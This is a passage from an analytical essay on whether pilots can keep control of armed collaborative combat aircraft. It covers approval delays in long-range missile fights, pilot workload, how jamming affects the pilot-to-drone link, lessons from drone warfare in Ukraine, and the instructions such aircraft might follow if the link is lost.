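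In X-62A flights in September 2024, separate from DARPA's continuing dogfighting programme, a human pilot flew the aircraft while software kept it inside limits that engineers had set. The limits held on all 14 test points, even when the pilot tried to break them, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). They covered flying, not firing, but they illustrate that Kendall's speed gap applies to people who decide during the fight, because software can apply a rule that someone wrote beforehand as quickly as any other instruction.

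A pilot in another cockpit cannot approve each burst of gunfire in a dogfight, but can pick the opponent before the CCA closes in and leave the timing of the shots to software. Pentagon policy already allows this for semi-autonomous weapons. So even where the speed premise is strongest, a person can still choose the target.

### The arithmetic of a long-range shot

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that beyond visual range has gradually become the main type of air combat as sensors and weapons have improved. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, found that guns accounted for 65 percent of air-to-air kills from 1965 to 1969 but only 5 percent between 1990 and 2002, according to an article excerpted on CSBA's *In the News* page. These figures suggest this shift but don't prove it, because pilots also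 fire missiles at aircraft they can see, and CSBA counted just 59 kills since the 1990s, most of them in the 1991 Gulf War.

Quick reactions may also have mattered less in past air wars than Kendall implied. CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* cites an Air Force analysis of 112 Vietnam War engagements, which concluded that 80 percent of the aircrew who were shot down did not know an attack was coming. Fast reflexes could not have helped them. Modern sensors give more warning than the human eye did, but finding the enemy first is still the main aim, and a side that spends ten seconds on approval loses part of any lead it has.

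Suppose that a CCA and an enemy fighter fly straight at each other at 270 metres per second each, and that the pilot directing the CCA needs ten seconds to approve a shot. In that time the two aircraft get 5.4 km closer. If both carry missiles that average 900 metres per second, a missile fired at 60 km takes about 51 seconds to arrive, because it and its target approach each other at a combined 1,170 metres per second.

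If the enemy fires at 60 km and the CCA waits for approval, the CCA fires from 54.6 km. Its missile has less distance to cover, so it arrives about 57 seconds after the enemy's launch. The ten-second wait has cost between five and six seconds. The enemy's missile still gets there first, but by then the CCA's missile has been flying for over 40 seconds and may be close enough to finish the attack with its own seeker. The same calculation works for shorter distances:

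| Distance when the enemy fires | Enemy's missile arrives after | CCA fires after | CCA's missile arrives after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km | 51 s | 10 s | 57 s |
| 30 km | 26 s | 10 s | 31 s |
| 12 km | 10 s | 10 s | 16 s |

The CCA's missile is between five and six seconds late in every row, but the time the CCA has left varies with range. At 12 km the enemy's missile arrives at about the same moment as the pilot's approval, so the CCA may never fire. On these assumptions, a ten-second wait is fatal below about 12 km, and a three-second wait is fatal below about 3.5 km.

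In a real fight, missiles slow down as they coast, and pilots usually turn away after firing to make themselves harder to hit. This favours the aircraft that fires first, because it can turn sooner and from further away, so the table probably understates the disadvantage of waiting at long range.

Waiting for a human decision causes no delay if the pilot can approve the shot before the missile is in range. If the CCA's sensors find the enemy at 100 km and its missile is useful only from 60 km, the pilot has 74 seconds to decide while the aircraft close the distance. Waiting becomes a disadvantage when a target is detected late, as a stealthy fighter might be, or when the target is itself an incoming missile.

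Some delays also don't depend on how fast a person thinks. American crews in Vietnam struggled to use the full range of their radar-guided missiles because they first had to confirm that a target was an enemy, and their equipment for telling friend from foe was unreliable. Faster software would have shortened that wait only if it could also identify aircraft better.

### One target or eight

The number of shots matters more than how long any single approval takes. The FQ-44A should eventually carry up to four AIM-120s, radar-guided missiles with a longer range than the Sidewinder, according to CHIP's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026), a Polish article on the F-22's flight with the YFQ-44A. Two FQ-44As would give an F-22 pilot up to eight AIM-120s in addition to the six aboard the F-22.

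If the pilot approves the eight targets one by one, at ten seconds each, the last approval comes after 80 seconds, when the two sides would be about 17 km apart. An enemy missile fired at 60 km would arrive when the pilot had approved five. A single approval covering all eight takes ten seconds, which is the case in the first row of the table. Approving each shot separately is therefore a serious handicap in a crowded fight, but a person who approves eight particular aircraft at once has still chosen the targets.

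Quicker approvals would help too. Eight approvals at three seconds each would take 24 seconds, but the pilot would have to judge a new target every three seconds while flying a fighter. The ten-second figure is an assumption, and the Air Force has published no figure to replace it. CHIP noted that after the October flight, the Air Force disclosed neither the delay in the system nor how often the pilot intervened.

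If the software fires as soon as it has a target, the supervising pilot can only stop the next shot. Designers could instead have it announce each shot and wait five seconds for an objection, during which the aircraft would get 2.7 km closer to each other. The software could do this for all eight targets at once, so the delay would not grow with the number of targets. But the pilot would then have five seconds to check eight targets, and would probably check very few of them.

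### Tests beyond visual range

The X-62A took a step towards long-range combat in April 2026, when AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer it through 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). The target was a T-38 jet trainer, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a drone test pilot, had noted that the X-62A programme lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents, and these flights filled part of that gap. But an intercept only brings one aircraft into position against another, and the testers had already decided that the T-38 was the target. Parallel flights also tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users,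 according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

DARPA's main effort is the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme. In November 2022 DARPA asked companies for AI agents that could fight in groups of aircraft beyond visual range, DefenseScoop (2022) reported. In July 2026 an AI agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in the programme's first autonomous flight. A test pilot took off, handed over control and took it back to land, according to Aerospace America.

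Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed the programme, said that DARPA's agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. The new aircraft have the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet, so the agents will have no more information than a human pilot would. He also said that all earlier work by DARPA and the Air Force had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. That claim does not seem to account for the X-62A's infrared intercepts three months earlier, which the Air Force had not yet made public.

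The AIR flights will begin with dogfights and move on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, until the aircraft are out of sight of each other. They will then progress to two against two and four against four, and at some point will add electronic warfare and simulated missiles. Valpiani said a new human pilot needs perhaps one or two years to become proficient at four against four. At four against four, the agents will have to divide up targets and manage their weapons, which would bring them closer to a real firing decision than dogfighting does. DARPA could test the speed premise directly by flying the same scenario with and without a person approving each shot.

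Results are probably some way off. One contractor's work on AIR runs through 2028, according to *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (Aviation Week, September 2026) described mock AI dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. In DARPA's own announcement (2026), Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far to trust it. So Kendall's claim that the faster side wins has experimental support in dogfights, but at the ranges where CCAs are most likely to fight, it still rests mostly on reasoning like that in the table.

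Even good test results would deserve some caution. Before the Vietnam War, American testing suggested that the AIM-7 Sparrow would down its target 71 percent of the time and the AIM-9 Sidewinder 65 percent. From 1965 to 1968, their combat success rates were 8 and 15 percent, according to CSBA, partly because engineers had designed them to hit large bombers flying straight, not small fighters turning hard.

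### How much one pilot can handle

If the number of decisions is the real limit, the pilot's attention matters more than the pilot's reflexes. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators, and that "we risk drowning people in the data" once the Air Force has connected all its systems. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he wanted the software to reduce a very complicated battle to a few simple, largely intuitive choices for the person "responsible for making lethal decisions". Cropsey cares about speed as much as Kendall does, and wants American decisions to move at "light speed" compared with everything around them, but in his account a person still decides what to shoot.

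Officials and companies have suggested ratios from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter, and the Air Force has not settled on one. If each CCA carried four missiles, the pilot would have 12 to 32 shots to approve. Approving them separately, at ten seconds each, would take from two minutes to more than five, which is far too long for the fight in the table even with any plausible improvement in the pilot's reaction time.

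There is little public evidence on how many CCAs a pilot can direct. In Navy simulator training, F-35 pilots used touchscreen tablets to control several CCAs at once against what the Navy called complex threats. Fletcher (2026), in *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*, reported that the pilots completed the training successfully. Neither her article nor the Navy's account, reproduced in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*, gives the number of CCAs per pilot, the number of mistakes or any measure of workload. The training shows that pilots can control several CCAs at once in a simulator, but not how their performance changes as the number rises from two to eight.

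DARPA has worked on a related problem for longer. In 2020, Javorsek hoped that AI would do the dogfighting while the pilot aboard acted as a "battle manager" for several aircraft. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted the cockpits of two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that record pilots' physical responses, to see whether pilots trust the AI enough to hand over the flying and concentrate on the wider battle. Trusting the AI doesn't mean a pilot can handle the wider battle, but a pilot who keeps checking on the AI will have less attention for anything else.

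According to Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in a 2022 paper that the Air Force had to ensure that directing CCAs did not overwhelm pilots. She also argued that pilots had to be able to trust the aircraft and keep control of them in chaotic fights.

Overload is a good reason to take work away from the pilot, but some tasks are much easier to give up than others. Fighter pilots already fly their own aircraft, manage sensor data, assess threats and decide when to release weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. Software can fly the CCAs, point their sensors, track every aircraft and work out which missile should go to which target, while the pilot still decides which aircraft to attack. In the example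 of the enemy found at 100 km, that decision takes ten of the 74 seconds available.

A quick approval can be a poor decision. A pilot who has ten seconds to review eight targets that software has found, identified and ranked is mostly judging the software's summary. Kendall later argued that machines may come to choose targets better than people, and someone who agrees could say that this kind of approval adds little but delay. That objection is fair when the pilot knows nothing that the software doesn't. But a pilot may have heard on the radio that a friendly formation is coming home by an unplanned route, or may know that the commander wants no fighting near a certain border. A few seconds are enough to use that knowledge, as long as the display shows plainly where the targets are.

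Overload is therefore a reason to automate nearly everything around the firing decision, and the timing of each shot. It is a reason to automate the choice of targets only when targets appear too fast for a person to deal with even in groups. This could well happen in a large war, and would happen sooner with eight CCAs per pilot than with three.

The Air Force could also give each pilot fewer CCAs, or put more people in the air to direct them. Scientific American's *Future "Top Guns" Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft* reports that John Stillion, who wrote CSBA's study, imagined bomber-size aircraft full of missiles that would command groups of drones. Such an aircraft could carry several people to share the decisions, though it would also be a bigger target. To choose sensibly among these options, the Air Force would need to give pilots increasing numbers of CCAs in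 a simulator, include a few wrong targets, and count how many of those the pilots catch.

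## Can jamming cut the link between a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft?

Even if the software leaves the pilot few decisions, the pilot's answers still have to reach the CCA. A jammer can cut some radio links easily and others hardly at all, depending mostly on how far apart the two aircraft are and how much data they exchange. Under the same jamming, an F-22 pilot could lose the video from a CCA 20 km away and still send it a short message approving a shot. Petraeus and Flanagan's claim that electronic warfare cuts the link is therefore too general for air combat, though it is stronger for aircraft that people control from far away.

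### How a jammer competes with a radio

A jammer transmits on the frequency a receiver is tuned to, and the receiver loses the message if the jamming it picks up is too strong relative to the signal. Ghashghai (2004) explains in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the Air Force, that jamming acts on the receiver. An enemy therefore has to jam the CCA to block the pilot's approval, and the fighter to block the CCA's reports of what it has found.

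The usual measure is the ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver, J/S:

J/S = (Pj × Gj × Rs²) / (Ps × Gs × Rj²)

Pj is the jammer's power, and Gj is its antenna gain, meaning how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver. Ps and Gs are the power and gain of the friendly transmitter. Rs and Rj are the distances to the receiver from the friendly transmitter and from the jammer. The distances are squared because radio energy spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of teaching slides, gives the same formula inverted, as signal over jamming. The formula assumes that nothing blocks either path and that the receiver's antenna picks up both transmitters equally well.

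Suppose an F-22 transmits to a CCA 20 km away with 100 W and an antenna gain of 10 dBi, which concentrates the power tenfold. An enemy jammer 200 km from the CCA transmits 10 kW with a gain of 20 dBi, which concentrates the power a hundredfold. The jammer's effective power is 1,000 times the fighter's, but it is ten times as far away, which reduces that advantage by a factor of 100, so the jamming reaches the CCA ten times as strong as the signal. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB is a factor of 100 and 3 dB is about a factor of 2. Here the jamming is 10 dB stronger than the signal.

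A jamming signal stronger than the pilot's does not necessarily cut the link. In one of the Academy's examples, a radio that guides a missile keeps working until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. This is possible if the sender combines each bit with a fast code, which spreads the message over much more bandwidth than the data require. The receiver uses the same code to recover the message, and the same operation spreads out the jamming. This strengthens the signal relative to the jamming by a factor of roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate.

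If the fighter spreads its transmission over 10 MHz, an approval sent at 100 bits per second gains a factor of 100,000, or 50 dB. The jamming is 10 dB stronger than the signal before this gain, so the approval ends up 40 dB above the jamming and gets through. Video sent at 5 million bits per second gains only a factor of 2, or 3 dB, so it ends up 7 dB below the jamming and does not get through.

### What the pilot can still see

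The orders that pilots have given CCAs so far are short, and a few hundred bits would probably be enough for any of them. In the February 2026 flight with the MQ-20, the orders went over a tactical data link, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). It's much harder to send the pilot enough information to judge whether an order to fire would be right.

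Ghashghai assumes that a receiver needs the signal to be about 12 dB above the noise for each bit, which limits the link in the example to at most about 63,000 bits per second. Ghashghai describes how the Common Data Link, which the military uses to send imagery from surveillance aircraft, resists jamming in the same way, by sending data more slowly. It can drop from about 270 Mbit/s to 10 Mbit/s, which gains about 14 dB.

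In Ghashghai's most demanding case, an aircraft takes a radar image of 37 million pixels, or about 300 million bits. Sending it over the jammed link would take well over an hour. But software on the aircraft can pick out a suspicious object and send only that part of the image. At eight bits per pixel, a piece 100 pixels square is 80,000 bits. The table shows transmission times for different distances between the F-22 and the CCA, with the jammer still 200 km away.

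| Distance between the aircraft | Most data the link can carry | Time to send a 100-bit approval | Time to send one small image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 km | 1,000 kbit/s | under 1 ms | 0.1 s |
| 20 km | 63 kbit/s | 2 ms | 1.3 s |
| 50 km | 10 kbit/s | 10 ms | 8 s |
| 100 km | 2.5 kbit/s | 40 ms | 32 s |

At every distance in the table, an approval takes a fraction of a second to send. At 100 km, though, one small image takes half a minute, and images of eight targets would take more than four minutes. So in this case jamming prevents the pilot from receiving evidence long before it prevents the pilot from sending an approval.

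How much that matters depends on which aircraft has detected the target. If the F-22's radar has found it, the CCA may not need to send anything. Sandboxx's *The Air Force wants drones on steroids to accompany its future fighters* described a similar plan, in which the pilot of a crewed fighter would detect threats with the fighter's sensors and then direct the CCAs. Beyond visual range, there is usually no useful video to send, and a target's position, speed and probable type take up little data.

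The difficult case is a CCA sent well ahead of the fighter to detect things the fighter can't. Its software sends the pilot a summary, perhaps with one small image, which the pilot can't check against the sensor data. This is a greater rubber-stamping risk than a complete loss of contact, because the pilot's approval would still arrive and look like human control.

A jammer may also block only one direction. In *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, Warrington (2022) treats one-way contact between ground radios as the jammer's second-best result, after complete silence. If the CCA can receive but the fighter can't, the pilot no longer knows what the CCA has found but can still order it to hold fire. If only the fighter can receive, the pilot can watch the CCA make a mistake but can't stop it.

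### A nearby fighter or a distant ground station

Kendall planned for CCAs to operate on short links. In September 2024 he told reporters that armed CCAs had to be "under tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications, a direct radio path with nothing in the way (Breaking Defense, 2024). A CCA that lost contact would return to base by default, which he wanted to avoid because it would take the aircraft out of the fight.

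Two aircraft at 10,000 metres have a direct radio path over more than 800 km, so the curve of the Earth will rarely block the link between an F-22 and its CCA. A ground station can reach an aircraft at that height only out to about 400 km. Controlling a CCA from further away requires a relay or a satellite.

Satellites lack the fighter's main advantage, which is being much closer to the CCA than the jammer is. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so if it used the fighter's transmitter, its signal at the CCA would be about 3 million times weaker than the fighter's signal from 20 km. Satellites make up much of this difference with more power and much narrower beams. An antenna on top of the CCA also points away from jammers on the ground.

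The enemy can also jam the satellite's own receiver, which picks up orders from the ground. The jammer doesn't have to be near the fighting. Anywhere in the satellite's view, it is about as far from the satellite as the friendly ground station is. The distances in the formula then cancel, and the signal with more effective power prevails unless the satellite's antenna can block signals from the jammer's location. Satellites in low orbit are harder to jam because they are much closer and more numerous, but they are still hundreds of kilometres from the CCA.

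Delay is a smaller problem. Sending a report to the ground through a geostationary satellite and getting a reply takes about half a second, which hardly matters if the person needs ten seconds to decide.

The ground station is also a target. A May 2026 Mitchell Institute paper argues that fixed command sites are predictable and that China and others can now strike them from long range. It recommends spreading sensors and communications across mobile sites on the ground and in the air.

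The Air Force may end up controlling CCAs both from nearby cockpits and from distant command centers. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* treats command of the CCAs as an open question, and Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* describes a trial with an F-35 in which the equipment included a beyond-line-of-sight communications layer. Jamming is a much stronger argument against control by a commander in a distant building than against control by a pilot 20 km behind the CCA.

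### What each side can do about it

The best defence against jamming is often an antenna that combines many small elements so that it receives almost nothing from the jammer's direction, a technique known as nulling. Ghashghai puts the benefit at 20 to 60 dB for typical airborne systems, depending on the number of jammers and elements and on how the aircraft is moving. Even 20 dB would raise the capacity of the 20 km link from 63 kbit/s to about 6 Mbit/s, enough for the video that failed earlier.

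Directional transmitting antennas also help, because more of the power reaches the receiver. The manufacturer Collins has tested a link for uncrewed aircraft that radiates only towards its receivers, according to FlightGlobal. In the test, the link carried video and control data from a small jet to a receiver on the ground, which is easier than linking two aircraft that are both turning hard.

A third aircraft can act as a relay. If it flies halfway between the F-22 and the CCA, each half of the link carries about four times as much data as the direct link would. But the link breaks if an enemy shoots down the relay, so relays are most useful when there are several.

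Many radios also hop between frequencies, so a jammer has to follow them. Warrington describes "reactive" jammers, which listen for a transmission and then jam it immediately. In the worked case, the fighter's signal has to reach the jammer and the jamming then has to reach the CCA, so the jamming arrives more than a millisecond late. The Academy's slides describe an Army radio that changes frequency 111 times a second. It stays on each frequency for about nine milliseconds, which gives the jammer plenty of time. A radio that hops more than about 800 times a second will have changed frequency before the jamming arrives.

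The enemy can respond by using more power, adding jammers or moving closer. Ten 10 kW jammers would cut the link's capacity to a tenth, or about 6 kbit/s at 20 km, which would slow the images but not the approvals. A single 10 kW jammer would have to come within about 8 km of the CCA to block the 100-bit approval. An aircraft carrying it that close would be an easy target because its signal would reveal its position to everyone in the area.

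These figures are for a single jammer and a link that works as designed, but real links will drop in and out as aircraft turn and jammers switch on and off. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* predicts that forces will have to communicate in short, irregular bursts. Per-shot approval can still work under those conditions if there is time to spare. In the earlier example of an enemy found at 100 km, a few brief connections within the 74 seconds available would be enough to send a summary and get an answer.

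Jamming is a better argument against relying on a supervisor than against asking for approval early, because a link that works for one second in every twenty leaves the collaborative combat aircraft unsupervised most of the time.

### Silence by choice

A force can also cut the link deliberately, because transmitting can help the enemy find the sender. TWZ's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* notes that the enemy can use the link's signals to detect a drone and to locate and attack its controller. This may be a bigger problem than jamming for an F-22, which depends on being hard to detect.

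Transmitting at higher power helps a signal get through jamming but also makes it easier for the enemy to detect. Nulling, which makes an antenna less sensitive in the jammer's direction, doesn't prevent detection. Ghashghai calculated that ground receivers could detect a link carrying about 1 Mbit/s from more than 100 km away, even if its antenna leaked only a tenth as much power towards them as one that radiates equally in all directions.

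Short messages are much safer. In Ghashghai's example, cutting a transmission from ten seconds to ten milliseconds means the listener needs a signal nearly 30 times as strong, so it has to be more than five times closer. Sending an approval over the 20 km link takes a few milliseconds, while video has to be transmitted for as long as the pilot watches it. Lasers would be safer still. Ghashghai rates them the most robust option above about 12 km, where clouds don't block the beam, though fighters often fly lower than that even though they can reach it.

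Supervision fits radio silence better than requiring approval does, because the pilot transmits only to object. If the software chooses well, the F-22 never has to reveal itself by transmitting. But the CCA cannot tell whether the pilot has no objection or jamming blocked the objection, so it fires either way. If it needed approval, it would hold fire when jamming blocked the pilot's message.

A commander can also issue the orders before the silence begins. Ceder (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Navy gave an MQ-20 a mission plan that told it what to do and when, and the aircraft carried it out. Unlike jamming, silence is the force's own choice, so a pilot who sees a doubtful target can decide to transmit for a few milliseconds to stop the shot. The need for silence therefore makes per-shot approval harder but not impossible.

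### What happened in Ukraine

Most of the evidence that jamming drives people out of combat decisions comes from the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Operators said that small, cheap first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, usually succeed in only 10 to 15 percent of missions, though very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Most of these drones are meant to crash into their targets, so a failed mission usually means a lost drone.

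Jamming is only part of the reason drones miss their targets. Russian units put small jammers around valuable equipment, each covering 200 to 300 metres, and run more powerful ones over much larger areas. CSIS also blames the difficulty of flying the drones, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and targets that move. The video can lag by two or three seconds, enough to make a pilot miss a moving vehicle even without jamming.

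Ukrainian companies responded with modules that take over the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds and confirms a target on the video, then flips a switch. Software on the drone tracks the target and steers into it without needing a radio link. Because pilots can lock on from outside the jammed area, often about a kilometre away, the small jammers take effect too late.

CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though the midpoints of those ranges suggest about fivefold. The figures come from interviews, partly with companies that make the modules, and some of the gain comes from operators needing less skill. Even so, the gain is large enough that the technique probably works well. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent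 of the nearly 2 million it built that year.

With these drones, a person chose the target before jamming cut the link, and the drone then finished the attack itself, much like a semi-autonomous weapon under Pentagon policy. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left engagement decisions to people. Russia's V2U drone, however, reportedly picks its own targets.

Russia and Ukraine both use some drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and keeps the pilot in control to the end. The enemy can't jam the fibre by radio, and neither end has to transmit anything that would reveal its position. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. These drones are strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves only a choice between defeat and autonomy, because armies under some of the heaviest jamming in the world accepted these drawbacks to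 keep a pilot steering. They may have done so less out of principle than because a human pilot still aims better than cheap software.

Better radios also helped drones resist jamming. Skydio, an American company, found that its X2 drone failed badly in Ukraine because it used fixed frequencies, so it designed a successor that can resist jamming. Shield AI, another American company, flew its V-BAT surveillance aircraft against seven powerful jammers at once. The V-BAT then flew about 95 km beyond the front line, found a Russian air defence battery and sent back coordinates that Ukrainian forces used to strike it. Shield AI organized the demonstration, so it was not an independent test, but the link evidently carried the coordinates over a long distance.

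### What carries over to fast jets

A first-person-view drone flies low, with a light radio, towards a jammer that may be on its target. Hills can block its pilot's signal, but they would not block the link between two jets at 10,000 metres. Jets can also carry better antennas. Ghashghai estimated that a 250-element antenna, with its controller and power supply, would weigh about 45 pounds (20 kg), which is far too heavy for a small drone but easy for a jet to carry. The Ukrainian success rates therefore don't indicate how often a CCA would lose contact with a nearby fighter.

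Altitude also exposes a CCA to more jammers. At 10,000 metres, it is in view of every ground jammer within about 400 km, while a low drone is hidden from nearly all of them. Over the coast of a country that has spent years preparing its air defences, many jammers could target the same CCA at once.

Controlling a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) through a fibre-optic cable is not practical. At 270 metres per second, the aircraft would use up 20 km of cable in 74 seconds, and the cable might break sooner if the aircraft turned.

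Machine guidance in the last stretch of an attack also works in air combat, and air forces have long had it in fire-and-forget missiles. A pilot could similarly approve targets before the CCA enters the worst of the jamming, but enemy fighters are harder to track than trucks, and the approved formation may have split up by the time the CCA arrives.

Friendly jamming could also disrupt the link. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that his own side's jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones. An American force would jam enemy radars and radios in the same airspace where its pilots were trying to reach their CCAs, and some of that jamming could drown out the signals that aircraft use to identify each other.

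The most important lesson is probably how fast the two sides adapt. Skydio had built the X2 to requirements the American military wrote in the early 2010s with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where there was little or no jamming. A CCA's radio could likewise do well in tests in 2026 and a few years later meet jammers whose designers have studied it. The aircraft will therefore need instructions for losing contact, even if by the arithmetic that should be rare.

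## What human judgment remains once the link is lost?

When a CCA loses contact with its pilot, it can't receive new orders, but it still has the orders it took off with and any the pilot sent before the link failed. It may therefore still be carrying out a human decision, which people who argue from jamming tend to overlook. The fight keeps changing, so how much human judgment remains depends mostly on how specific the order was and how long ago someone gave it.

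### What a commander can settle in advance

Many drones already carry instructions for what to do if they lose their link. TWZ describes small drones that either enter a planned holding pattern, where they may regain contact, or fly back to a set point. It notes that the mission fails either way. A CCA could do the same, but its commander would have other options too. The table lists five, roughly in order of how much each leaves to the software.

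| Instruction if the link fails | What a person has decided | When | What is left to the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go home, or circle until contact returns | The CCA should not fight out of contact | Before take-off | The route, and how to avoid threats |
| Stay, but hold fire | The CCA is worth risking, but no shot is worth taking unseen | Before take-off | Where to fly and what to observe |
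| Finish an attack on a chosen target | Which aircraft to attack | Seconds or minutes before the link fails | Whether it is still following the right aircraft, and when to fire |
| Defend itself only | The CCA may use force to survive | Before take-off | Whether something is an attack, and how to answer it |
| Fire on a class of target within an area and period | Which kinds of aircraft, where, and until when | Before take-off or in flight | Whether each aircraft it meets belongs to the class, and which to shoot |

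Returning home is the safest instruction for a CCA that loses contact, but it is also much of the reason the argument from jamming is strong. An enemy who knows about the instruction can remove the CCA from the battle just by jamming its link, which is why Kendall disliked it as a default. The danger is smaller if the link is hard to jam. In the calculation for a fighter 20 km behind its CCA, one 10 kW jammer would have to come within about 8 km to block a short approval message, though ten could do it from about 25 km.

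A CCA that holds fire after losing its link can still draw missiles away from the crewed fighters, because enemy pilots can't tell that it won't shoot. But it can't report what it has found until the link returns, and an enemy who worked out the rule would ignore it.

How much a self-defence order permits depends on what counts as an attack. A CCA can turn away from an incoming missile, release decoys or jam the missile's seeker without knowing who fired it. To shoot back, its software has to identify the aircraft that launched the missile. If the order also lets the CCA shoot at any fighter whose radar is tracking it, the order permits nearly as much as a general order to attack, because in a large air battle both sides track everything they can.

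A commander can also combine these instructions. For two minutes after the link fails, the CCA might finish its attack on four fighters the pilot has chosen, if it has tracked them continuously. After that it might only defend itself, and after ten minutes it might go home. Software can follow this schedule without any contact. A person made every choice in it, but made them without seeing how the battle would change after the link failed.

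Any limit on area also requires the CCA to know where it is, and an enemy who jams the radio link will probably jam satellite navigation as well. TWZ also lists settings for this case, which let a drone carry on with a rougher idea of its position, loiter, head in a direction where it may regain a good fix, go home or destroy itself. TWZ suggests carrying on only where the geography is not sensitive. Instruments for navigating without satellites typically drift by a kilometre or two an hour, so a CCA with a half-hour order could compensate by staying a few kilometres inside its boundary. That margin would take up little of a large block of sky over the ocean, but more of a narrow one that ends at a neutral country's border.

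### Weapons that already fly out of contact

Air forces have long accepted a gap between the last human decision and the strike. A long-range radar-guided missile such as the AIM-120 spends most of its flight with its own radar off. The fighter gives it the target's position and course at launch and radios updates as it flies. Near the end, the missile switches on its radar, searches the air ahead and homes in on what it finds. If the updates stop early, it flies to the target's last predicted position and searches there.

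If the updates stop 20 seconds before the missile's radar switches on, a target flying at 250 metres per second could by then be anywhere within 5 km of its last reported position, an area of about 79 km². By firing, the pilot has in effect judged that nothing else is likely to be in that area. Pentagon policy treats such a missile as semi-autonomous on that basis.

Cruise missiles stay out of contact for much longer. A Tomahawk or a JASSM, an American air-launched missile, compares its sensor images with stored images of its target and breaks off if they don't match closely enough. Some anti-ship missiles can choose among several types of target by rules that planners set before launch. TWZ notes that planners give most of these missiles a single target or a few alternates, and thinks this has spared them the moral scrutiny that autonomous weapons attract. Their targets are also mostly buildings,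 so a decision made an hour earlier is usually still sound.

The Israeli Harpy is closer to the last row of the table. According to Just Security, this drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s and is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Its users probably accept this because air-defence radars emit a distinctive signal. Fighters are harder to identify because they can fly with their radar off, and opposing air forces sometimes fly the same model.

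Each of these weapons is tightly limited. The AIM-120 is out of contact for less than a minute, the cruise missile has a fixed target, and the Harpy attacks only one easily recognized type of target. A CCA with a broad order to hunt fighters for an hour would have none of those limits. It could also repeat a mistake, because it could carry more than one missile and keep flying after firing the first. The history of these weapons is therefore good evidence that human judgment can outlast a radio link, but it offers little support for such a loose order.

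### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose an F-22 pilot tells a CCA to attack "that flight of aircraft", and the link fails before the CCA is in range. If the CCA isn't tracking the flight itself, the area in which the aircraft could be is a circle whose radius is their speed multiplied by the time since anyone last saw them:

A = π × (v × t)²

The area where the flight could be grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay quadruples it. At 250 metres per second, that area is about 700 km² after one minute. After ten minutes it is about 70,000 km², roughly the size of the Republic of Ireland.

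A large circle matters only if there are other aircraft in the sky. The last column of the table gives the average number of other aircraft inside the circle, assuming one for every 10,000 km², or 50 over an area nearly the size of Spain.

| Time since last contact | Radius | Area | Other aircraft inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 15 km | 700 km² | 0.07 |
| 3 minutes | 45 km | 6,400 km² | 0.6 |
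| 5 minutes | 75 km | 17,700 km² | 1.8 |
| 10 minutes | 150 km | 70,700 km² | 7 |

After one minute, an aircraft that the CCA finds inside the circle is very probably one the pilot meant. After a little less than four minutes, the circle contains on average one other aircraft, and after ten minutes it contains seven. The circle is a worst case, because fighters can't reverse instantly and usually have somewhere to go. But pilots who think they are about to be attacked do turn away, and a straight-line prediction then fails.

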